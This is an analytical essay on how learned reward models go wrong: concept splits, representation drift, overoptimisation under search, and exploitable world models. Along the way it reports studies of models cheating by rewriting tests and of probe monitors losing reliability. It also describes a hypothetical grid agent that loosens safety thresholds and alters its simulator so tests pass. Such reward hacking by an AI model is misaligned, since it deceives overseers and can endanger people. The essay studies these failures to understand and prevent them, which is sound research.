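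Concepts can merge as well as split. *Deep SPI* (2025) describes a small grid world with two marked cells, one on an upper branch and one on a lower branch. The action "right" is acceptable in both, but an agent that can't tell them apart cannot safely choose "up". PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave both cells the same code, and the best policy it could learn from that code was always to go right. The paper's method gave the cells different codes, and it guarantees that states of different value stay separate for all policies near the current one. This guarantee depends on information about value. An encoder that learns only from observations could merge two situations that look alike and differ only in reward, and refitting the weights could not then separate them.

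### Translating a goal into new concepts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers wrote its utility function, a score for each state of the world, in terms of the agent's own model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, a programmer might specify a temperature as the movement of atoms, but a quantum model of the same room may not contain atoms as well-defined objects.

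His proposal is to translate the states rather than rewrite the goal. Let $m$ map each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find $m$, de Blanc also introduces a map $m'$ in the other direction and looks for the pair that lets each ontology best imitate the other. In matrix form, the quantity to minimise is

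$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, m' T_0^x m) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 m) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, m T_1^x m') + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 m').$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ give the effects of action $x$ in the old and new ontologies, $A_0$ and $A_1$ give what the agent would observe in each state, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first term compares predicting an action's effects directly in the new ontology with translating to the old one, predicting there and translating back.

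In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several ways to map the new cells to the old ones. The best mapping matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second cell to the old second cell and the fourth to the old third. It mapped the middle cell to the old second and third cells with probability about one half each. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

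The example works well partly because the agent can see the ends of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. The corridor's structure determines only how well the two models predict each other, so it doesn't show whether the designers would want those utilities. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it cannot handle large ontologies.

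Unlike the agent in this example, an agent with a learned reward model continues to receive rewards from the reward function after its concepts change, so it can still discover which new concept matters. De Blanc noted that a goal defined purely in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, survives any change of ontology. He rejected this solution because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world, but that objection concerns specification gaming rather than errors in predicting the reward.

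Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, calls the general phenomenon model splintering. It occurs when a learner moves to a new model in which its old features, or a reward function defined on them, no longer apply cleanly. Often the new model is finer, so that one situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. Let $q$ be the map that takes a fine description $e$ back to the coarse one. A reward function $R^*$ on the finer model is an acceptable successor to the old reward function $R$ if

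$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation that the old model covered. There are usually many acceptable successors. If the natural ones agree about every situation that can occur, the extra detail is harmless. If they disagree, the reward function has splintered. For the fruit robot, any pair of weights that sums to 1 is an acceptable successor on the old fruit, and these successors disagree as soon as a glossy unripe fruit turns up.

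Armstrong's definition relies on a judgement about which successors are natural, since an unrestricted definition would count absurd ones, such as a rule that rewards all ripe fruit except one particular apple. It also implies that when an agent's concepts change many times, a series of natural translations can hide an ambiguity. For example, the robot might at first represent only colour and learn to value red. Later it enters a market full of red stones and continues to value red, and later still it acquires the concept of ripeness. If it translates its latest reward model into the new concepts, the result seems unambiguous, and it values red. But if it goes back to the original rewards, it finds that every rewarded fruit was both red and ripe, so those rewards don't determine which property it should value.

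### What an agent might do when a concept breaks down

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines that developers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI, edit the value function so that the AI strongly desires it, and then limit further updates so that the desire cannot fade. But the world model has to keep learning, and each of its concepts is a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the AI learns. Even if the concept stays the same, a new situation can fit some of its associations and violate others. Byrnes calls the difficulty of extending an old concept to new cases "concept extrapolation" (Armstrong uses the term for the solution).

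Byrnes considers three possible outcomes and says that the result would depend on the exact code. The AI might form a preference more or less at random. In the robot's case, some accident of training would divide the weight between "ripe" and "looks ripe", perhaps as 0.3 and 0.7. The AI might instead come to dislike every option and do nothing until other AIs outcompete it. Or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones that start out neutral, which would leave it indifferent to what it used to value. A robot whose two new features both start with a weight of 0 would no longer value picking fruit.

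These outcomes depend on Byrnes's assumption that something limits the updates. A reward model that refits on stored images would not remain indifferent, because weights of (0, 0) don't fit the rewards for the old fruit. It could still divide the weight arbitrarily, since any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the stored rewards. An agent that rarely observes its reward is in a similar position to Byrnes's AI between readings, because its concepts can change many times before a new reward arrives.

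Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because the concept of "human flourishing" misleadingly seems to extend smoothly to new cases. The phrase is partly a synonym for "good", so people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by their own reactions to it. An AI without human social instincts would have only the learned pattern to go on.

A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions they acquired in training. The commenter also doubts that people extrapolate well, because ancient Egyptians would probably disapprove of modern morality. Byrnes replies that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way. He agrees that today's language models are basically fine, mainly, he thinks, because they imitate human writing. But he expects reinforcement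 learning to have more influence over time, and later AIs not to rely on imitation at all. He leans towards expecting blatant failures from concept extrapolation, but admits that he has no crisp argument for this.

The most hopeful reply comes from research on natural abstractions. The central idea is that the world's structure leads many different learners to certain concepts, which they keep as they learn more. If "ripe" is such a concept, further learning will add detail without moving its boundary, and a reward model that depends on it will remain accurate. John Wentworth has used a related idea to argue that what people want may be simpler for an AI to learn than the nearby things they don't want. Developers could then look for a desire precise enough to survive any change of ontology.

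Byrnes considers this programme "not obviously doomed", but doesn't know of any concept that is precise, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other AIs. He also objects that a concept would have to stay precise in any world the AI could bring about, and different abstractions may be natural in a world transformed by new technology. This objection is stronger for powerful AIs than for a fruit robot, whose actions don't change what ripeness is. For the narrower question of reward prediction, natural abstractions would reduce the number of harmful splits, but they wouldn't help the agent determine which of two equally natural concepts, such as being ripe and looking ripe, its rewards had tracked.

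Concepts may also change through reasoning alone. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) considers language-model agents that carry what they learn from one session to the next. One risk it describes is "value systematization", Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian has gone through this process. An agent might begin to reflect in this way because two of its goals conflict, its developers encourage reflection, or it reaches a situation for which human preferences are poorly defined.

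A change of ontology could also be a trigger. The post gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people. Similarly, a language model that values conscious welfare might decide that consciousness doesn't exist. It could then keep valuing the intuitive concept, transfer the value to something else, or conclude that nothing matters. The conclusions of such reflection used to disappear at the end of a chat, but an agent that learns continually can store them in its memory or weights.

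This is an argument about what could happen, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether such agents would reflect on their goals at all. The mechanism differs from the fruit robot's because the agent changes its own values by reasoning instead of misreading them through a new code. If the reasoning and the stored conclusions are in ordinary language, other models can monitor them for worrying changes, which makes such changes easier to notice than a shift in a reward model's weights.

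### How far representations move in trained networks

The direct measurements from language models suggest that reinforcement learning moves existing concepts very little. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied two models with three to four billion parameters as they trained on coding problems. In one version of the training, the models could cheat by rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang looked for the directions in the models' internal representations that correspond to taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and being aware of an evaluation. For each concept, they took 60 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept and averaged the differences between the paired representations. They did this before training, after normal training, and after training with the chance to cheat.

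In every case, the direction after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, which means it had turned by about 8 degrees or less. If the fruit robot's axes had turned by 8 degrees instead of 90, its prediction for ripe red fruit would have fallen only from 1 to 0.99, and its prediction for the red stone from 0.5 to 0.43.

The inputs to a reward model can change even when a direction stays stable. As the models learned to cheat, their codes moved much further along the "shortcut" direction, so a reward model reading those codes would have received values that were rare before training. This method also cannot detect every split, because a concept could divide into two while the average difference between the sentences stayed almost the same.

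Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of a small language model as it trained on mathematics. They fitted a single sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal codes into more interpretable features, to 13 checkpoints together so that the features would be comparable across checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active mostly concerned formatting and the layout of the reasoning, such as the start of a new step, while some that represented the content of the problems became less active. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output.

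Where the change occurs matters because a reward model may read from those late layers. Chu's correction, for example, reads from the second-to-last layer. This may help explain why its output varied so much with evolving codes, although the two studies used different models and measures.

Representations can also shift more when training favors such shifts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a language model's representations shifted during reinforcement learning in ways that reduced the reliability of a probe reading them.

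Agents that learn from scratch are much less stable. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update of DQN, an agent that learns action values in Atari games, typically changes its preferred action in about 10% of states. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a tiny shift in value can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. The changes can also help the agent explore, and the paper reports that reducing them can lower performance.

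Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain where such changes come from. They define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the batch on which it has just trained. If the network corrects an error $\delta$ in its value for a state $s$, its value for another state $\bar s$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha \, \big(\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s)\big) \, \delta,$$

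where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size (actions are left out here for simplicity). The term in brackets measures how far the two states depend on the same parameters. For a linear reward model with fixed features, it is simply the product $\phi(\bar s) \cdot \phi(s)$. This product is 2 for ripe red fruit with itself and 1 for ripe red fruit with a red stone, so an update that raises the fruit's predicted reward by 0.2 raises the stone's by 0.1.

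Predictions can therefore change through the weights as well as through the representation. The full change is

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s) - \hat r_t(s) = w_t \cdot \big(\phi_{t+1}(s) - \phi_t(s)\big) + (w_{t+1} - w_t) \cdot \phi_{t+1}(s),$$

and in a network that trains all its layers together, both terms are usually present. Tang and Berseth show that the errors can compound, because churn in the values alters the policy, churn in the policy alters the values, and both bias the next update. This sharing of parameters is also what makes generalisation possible. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, an update for one state can damage the estimates for others, but it can also speed up learning by improving the estimates for similar states.

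These results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Most states outside a training batch are ones the agent has visited and will train on again, whereas nothing directly corrects the prediction for a state it never visits. But value functions probably churn more than reward models do, because a value function learns from targets that include its own changing estimates, while the reward for a given situation stays the same. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) cites moving targets, together with shifting data, as a cause of representation drift.

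The learner's design also makes a large difference. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), each round of training a continual learner on replayed past examples changed 4.39% of its predictions for the current batch. A mask that protects current predictions reduced this to 0.33%.

None of these experiments tests the case that matters most here, a large network that keeps acquiring concepts for years while its reward model has to adapt. The language models had already formed concepts from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning, which was brief and limited to a narrow task. Their stability is some evidence that well-established concepts persist, but little evidence about how often a lifelong learner would split an old concept or form a new one.

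### Drift in animal brains

Animals learn for years, and their neural codes change while their behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence from rodents, primates, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. It defines representational drift as a change in the neural representation of a task that accumulates over time without changing how well the animal performs it. The definition excludes temporary fluctuations, such as those caused by attention.

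The rate of drift varies greatly across the brain. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which supports rapid learning of new experiences, and slower in regions close to the senses or to the control of movement. Bats that fly fixed routes keep very stable spatial codes, and neurons in monkeys that respond to faces can keep their preferences for months. In the hippocampus, regular visits to the same environment make the code drift faster than the passage of time alone.

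Even when individual neurons drift, the information available from a large population often remains comparatively stable. The code can keep its overall geometry, meaning that the relative distances between its representations of different situations stay about the same. The lateral septum, which receives signals from the hippocampus, also has a more stable code than the hippocampus does. These findings are encouraging for the theory of the brain that Millidge and Byrnes share, because something in the brain evidently copes with a good deal of drift.

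However, a readout can fail even when the information in the code is stable. The fruit robot's code kept exactly the same information and geometry after its axes turned, but the old weights failed. A brain might avoid this failure because the drift is mostly in directions that later neurons don't read, or because those neurons keep adjusting. To adjust, they need a signal to learn from. The animal gets one regularly for a familiar route or food, but it gets none for situations it has only imagined.

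The definition of drift also makes the evidence look more favourable than it is. Van der Veldt and colleagues count a change as forgetting instead of drift if performance on a task gets worse. Every documented case of drift is therefore one in which performance did not get worse, so these cases cannot show how often it does.

It is unclear whether learning new things makes old representations drift faster. One study suggests that additional tasks speed up the drift of earlier representations in artificial networks, but another found that exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of their representation of a familiar one.

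## When does an error in the reward model become exploitable?

Rare rewards and a changing representation both leave errors in the reward model, but most of them never affect what the agent does. An error matters only if it changes a choice. Suppose option $a$ is truly better than option $b$, with rewards $r_a > r_b$, and the reward model's errors on them are $e_a$ and $e_b$ (positive for an overestimate). The agent wrongly picks $b$ when

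$$r_b + e_b > r_a + e_a, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad e_b - e_a > r_a - r_b.$$

Suppose an agent chooses between action $a$ and a worse action $b$, and the reward model's predictions differ from the true rewards by $e_a$ and $e_b$, with positive errors being overestimates. The agent picks $b$ only if $e_b - e_a$ exceeds the gap between the true rewards. A reward model that adds 3 to both predictions is badly wrong, but the agent's choice stays the same. If the agent does pick $b$, it loses at most $e_b - e_a$ in true reward.

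The fruit robot with weights (0.5, 0.5) predicts 0.5 for a red stone, which is worth 0, and 1 for a ripe red fruit. While there is ripe red fruit to pick, the error about stones costs nothing. Now give the robot a can of paint that can raise a stone's redness to 5. The painted stone has the code (0, 5), so the predicted reward is

$$0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 5 = 2.5,$$

against 1 for real fruit. The robot paints stones and earns nothing. Its weights are the same as before and still fit every reward it has ever received. What changed is the set of options, and any redness above 2 would have been enough.

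An overestimate can also be harmless. The weights (3, −2) fit the same two rewards and predict 3 for a ripe green fruit, which is worth 1. A robot with these weights would look for ripe green fruit, but it would lose nothing, because ripe red fruit is also worth 1.

### Why search favours overestimates

The painted stone depends on a particular flaw, but search finds overestimates even when the errors follow no pattern. Let the predicted reward of each option be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is then unbiased, because its average error over all options is zero.

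The agent scores 1,000 such options and takes the one with the highest prediction. The variances add, so $U$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning prediction is about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. $V$ and $X$ are interchangeable in the sum, so given $U = u$, they have the same expected value. Their expected values add up to $u$, so each is $u/2$, and the expected true reward is about 2.3.

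The other 2.3 is error. The agent has done much better than a random pick, which would earn 0 on average, but worse than the 3.24 it would have earned with perfect predictions, and much worse than it expected. For normal distributions with mean 0 and any variances, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

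If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the true reward would average only a fifth of the predicted reward. The top-rated of 1,000 options would then have a predicted reward of about 7.2 and a true reward of about 1.4. Larger errors therefore raise the predicted reward of the top-rated option while lowering its true reward.

### Heavy tails and errors that depend on the option

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Suppose, for example, that the size of the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ (for $x$ above 1), that over- and underestimates are equally likely, and that the true rewards are normal as before. The expected true reward of the winning option is then roughly as follows:

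| Options compared | With normal errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

A longer search keeps helping when errors are normally distributed. With these heavy-tailed errors, however, picking the option with the highest predicted reward from 1,000 gives a worse result than picking it from two, and picking it from a million is hardly better than choosing at random. If option quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high prediction most likely reflects both a good option and a large error. A single huge error is by far the most likely explanation when only the error has a heavy tail.

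*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general for an agent that picks at random among options whose predicted reward exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back down to that of a random option. If the independent error has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. Light-tailed, independent error therefore reduces the gain from search but doesn't reverse it. The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the true reward's. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true reward would still be half the predicted reward, by the symmetry argument. The paper also proves that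 the usual penalty on departing from known behaviour can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

The reassuring half of this result depends heavily on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for options worth between −1 and 1 but zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But at high thresholds nearly all the selected options come from the middling group, because only they have errors large enough to lift them that far. However hard the agent searches, the true reward then levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but options near the top of the group need slightly less luck, so they win in the end.)

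The painted stones are even worse, because the overestimate grows as the robot uses more paint while the true reward stays at 0. Errors of this kind can turn the gain from search into a loss even without a random heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by looking at the scores that two open reward models for chatbots gave to random strings and to text written by a chatbot. The scores on chatbot text looked approximately normal, though one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of predicted rewards, not of errors. If the errors are light-tailed, any fall in true reward under heavy search must come from dependence between the error and the option.

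### Measurements of overoptimisation

The classic demonstration of such a fall is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimised a chatbot's answers against each one. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

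The true reward rose at first and then fell, even as the predicted reward continued to rise. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, which measures how far its answers have shifted. The true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

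They think the selection effect lowers $\alpha$, so the true reward rises more slowly than the prediction. This effect can't explain why the true reward falls, because under the rule for normal variables it always rises with the prediction. They attribute $\beta$ mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do, as with the painted stone. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

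Later work supports this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes.

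In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable true reward rises slowly with more reward data. They repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest true reward that any amount of search achieved. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range of $M$. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

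Their theory treats the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed options. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the allowed divergence and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data, not more search, can raise this ceiling. The theorem assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside it, so a reward model that generalises well could exceed the bound. The result is still a concern for an agent that rarely observes its reward, because its ability to search may grow much faster than the number of rewards it observes.

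More accurate reward models are not always safer to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing, then trained other language models to write stories the judges preferred. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, stories by the models trained with immediate-answer judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

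In one case, a policy (the model that writes the stories) trained under a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained under the same judge before the judge's specialised training had reached 542 by that step. Like the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, this suggests that accuracy on a fixed test can miss errors that appear under optimisation. It is weaker evidence about which judges are better, because the gold judge was a model that answered immediately. When a different judge compared the best stories, the immediate-answer side won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

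### Three kinds of search

A reward model that is safe with one agent can be dangerous with another that searches differently. An agent whose policy changes slowly during training mostly tries variations on what it already does, so it finds an overestimate only if a path of rising predicted reward leads there. If it also observes the reward function's output along the way, it may discover the mistake before it has gone far. For example, a fruit robot that learned to add a little more paint each day would observe many rewards of 0.

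A slow search can still exploit a reward model's errors over time. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the slower method, gave broadly similar true rewards to best-of-$n$ at the same predicted reward, although it reached a somewhat higher peak. Their reward models stayed fixed throughout, so the errors could not be corrected during the slower search.

A more capable policy may also find errors sooner. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges, the policy with 4 billion parameters reached its peak rating at around step 320, and the one with 8 billion at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect between policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they measured how far each policy had diverged from the original when it peaked, not how many training steps it had taken.

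A planner that scores imagined states, such as MuZero, can compare many options before it acts. It can reach an overestimate by generating a single plan that contains it, without a gradual path leading there. The calculation for 1,000 options therefore applies within a single decision, though the effect is somewhat weaker because similar plans share errors. The planner may also reach imagined codes that no real observation would produce and that are unlike anything the reward model was trained on. But it usually carries out only the first step or two before planning again, which gives it a chance to detect the error if it gets a reading.

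The fruit robot with paint belongs to a third type, an agent that can build situations the world doesn't already contain. It can push a feature far beyond any value in its experience, and with a linear reward model the overestimate grows in proportion. An error too small to affect the robot's choice among natural stones determines which stone it chooses once it can paint them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a capable coding agent runs an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random agent would be very unlikely to do this, because getting any change into the software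 takes skill.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than one acting at random, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designers want. Limited optimisation of an imperfect objective can still beat random behaviour. The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes, or groups of outcomes, are independent, so knowing some doesn't help predict others. It also assumes that the objective never changes. A reward model that keeps learning could avoid this result, but only if it is corrected before the agent does something irreversible.

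### When the world model is wrong as well

A planner applies its reward model to predicted situations, so it can be wrong about where a plan leads as well as about what the destination is worth. If the plan would really lead to situation $s$ but the world model predicts $\hat s$, the total error is

$$\hat r(\hat s) - r(s) = \big[\hat r(\hat s) - r(\hat s)\big] + \big[r(\hat s) - r(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the reward model's error about the imagined situation, and the second is the effect of imagining the wrong situation. The two can cancel, but search tends to select plans in which both are positive. Suppose the two errors and the true reward are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 plans then has a predicted reward of about 5.6 but a true reward of only about 1.9, a third of the prediction.

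The agent needs both an accurate reward model and an accurate world model. A fruit robot with the right reward weights, (1, 0), would still waste time painting green fruit if its world model predicted that red paint ripens it. The robot that paints stones predicts the effect of the paint perfectly, but its reward model is wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this asymmetry precise. It counts a world model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. This criterion is wider than the one used so far because it includes reversals between policies the agent would never choose. The paper proves that for every such reversal, some wrong reward function reverses the same two policies in the true environment. The converse is false, because if neither the reward for an action nor any policy's choice of action depends on the situation,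 every world model ranks the policies the same way and only an error about reward can reverse them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which exploitation stays below a chosen level.

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) tried to repair exploitable world models using human judgement. They describe an agent whose world model lets it pass through a wall, so it imagines reaching the goal in three steps instead of seven. If people are asked which imagined path does the task better, they may well choose the one through the wall. A reward model trained on their answers would then favour the world model's mistake. *RENEW* instead asks people which path is more physically realistic, and uses their answers to train the world model. It concentrates its questions where several copies of the world model disagree.

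In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the world models initially predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 97.2% with RENEW and to 93.2% with questions spread evenly. On the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the world model, while evenly spread questions made it worse. Comparisons contain little information, though, and learning a world model from scratch took about a million of them to match learning from 1,000 observed moves.

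The labels came from a program that knew the true outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy, not how much reward a planner lost. A planner can lose reward even when most predictions are right, because it can exploit a single wrongly predicted gap in a wall. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell has at most 400 moves to predict, and at 97.2% accuracy up to 11 of them would be wrong.

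An agent can correct errors in its world model on its own more easily than errors in its reward model, because it observes where each action led whether or not anyone supplies a reward reading.

### Underestimates

The weights (0.5, 0.5) also undervalue ripe green fruit, predicting a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. If picking a fruit takes effort equivalent to 0.6 reward and only ripe green fruit is left, the robot will expect to lose 0.1 and stay idle, when it could have gained 0.4. This error reduces the robot's reward but isn't exploited, because the search leads away from actions the model undervalues.

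Search also makes underestimates much less damaging than overestimates when there are many good options. For example, an agent might choose among 1,000 options whose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, using a reward model that is exactly right about all but one, picked at random. If the model overestimates that option by 10, the agent will choose it practically every time and lose about 3.2 on average. If the model underestimates it by 10, the agent's choice changes only when that option was the best, which happens one time in 1,000. The agent then takes the second best, which is about 0.3 worse.

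Underestimates matter more when good options are scarce, or when the reward model undervalues a whole class of them, as it does with green fruit. Methods that make an agent avoid uncertain situations deliberately accept that it will miss some good options, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that these methods give up some exploration and generalisation. Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. An overestimate leads the agent to situations where a reward reading could reveal the error, whereas a robot that never picks green fruit gets no readings that could correct its underestimate.

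## Does further experience correct the errors?

When a reward reading contradicts the agent's prediction, the simplest learning rule moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

$$\hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \alpha\,(r - \hat r).$$

Here $r$ is the observed reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the share of the error that each reading removes. After $n$ readings from the same situation, the error is $(1-\alpha)^n times$ the original. Suppose the fruit robot overestimates the reward for a red stone by 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, observing a reward of zero 20 times reduces the error to $0.5 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.06.

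By this calculation, an error should not last long in a situation the agent encounters repeatedly. But Millidge's theory of empathy is based on an error that seems to last a lifetime. Byrnes objects that ordinary learning would soon remove it.

### Another person's cookie

Millidge's theory in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* starts with an animal whose reward function is entirely selfish. Separate concepts for "I am in pain" and "someone else is in pain" would take about twice the space and twice the data to learn, so a world model that compresses well represents the two similarly. If the reward model generalises smoothly, training on the animal's own pain will also make it predict something bad when another animal is hurt. The animal will then want to prevent the other's pain. Empathy can therefore arise without an evolved instinct for kindness, though Millidge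 thinks evolution has since strengthened it in some settings and suppressed it in others. The theory also implies that empathy should grow with similarity, and Millidge points out that people empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, and a child who loves tofu may well feel good about feta on first seeing it. That feeling ends with the first bite, and no adult likes feta because they like tofu. "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" differ at least as much, since only the first leads to a taste and a full stomach. A world model must represent them differently to predict well, and the reward model can learn from the difference. Byrnes expects the spillover of good feeling to last less than five minutes.

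In an online exchange about the same idea, he gives numbers. The value of being about to eat a cookie is 10, and the value of seeing Joe about to eat one is 2, because the two codes overlap. The actual rewards are 10 and 0. Nothing further follows the cookie, so the value function's update has the same form as the correction rule. The first time Joe eats, the error is −2, and at a learning rate of 0.1 (Byrnes doesn't specify one) the value falls to 1.8. The next error is −1.8, and so on:

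| Cookies Joe has eaten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Joe being about to eat | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

This treats the two values as separate entries, but Millidge argues that they share a code. Sharing complicates the correction but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the value is a sum of weights, with 2 for "someone eats a cookie", 8 for "it's me" and 0 for "it's Joe". Each time Joe eats a cookie, the agent lowers both the shared weight and Joe's, so it undervalues its own cookies until it eats another. If the two experiences keep alternating, the weights settle at about 1.33, 8.67 and −1.33, which gives the correct predictions of 10 for the agent's cookies and 0 for Joe's.

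The shared weight is still positive, though, so the agent will predict 1.33 the first time it watches a stranger eat a cookie. After it has learned about ten different people, it will predict 0.33 for the eleventh. Predictions for new people therefore improve only gradually, unless the representation has a feature for "someone other than me", in which case learning from Joe's cookies can correct the prediction for everyone. If the two codes were identical, further experience would not correct the error. With equally frequent cookies, the prediction would stay around 5 for both. Byrnes's argument about prediction makes identical codes unlikely, because an agent that couldn't tell who was eating would get many other things wrong.

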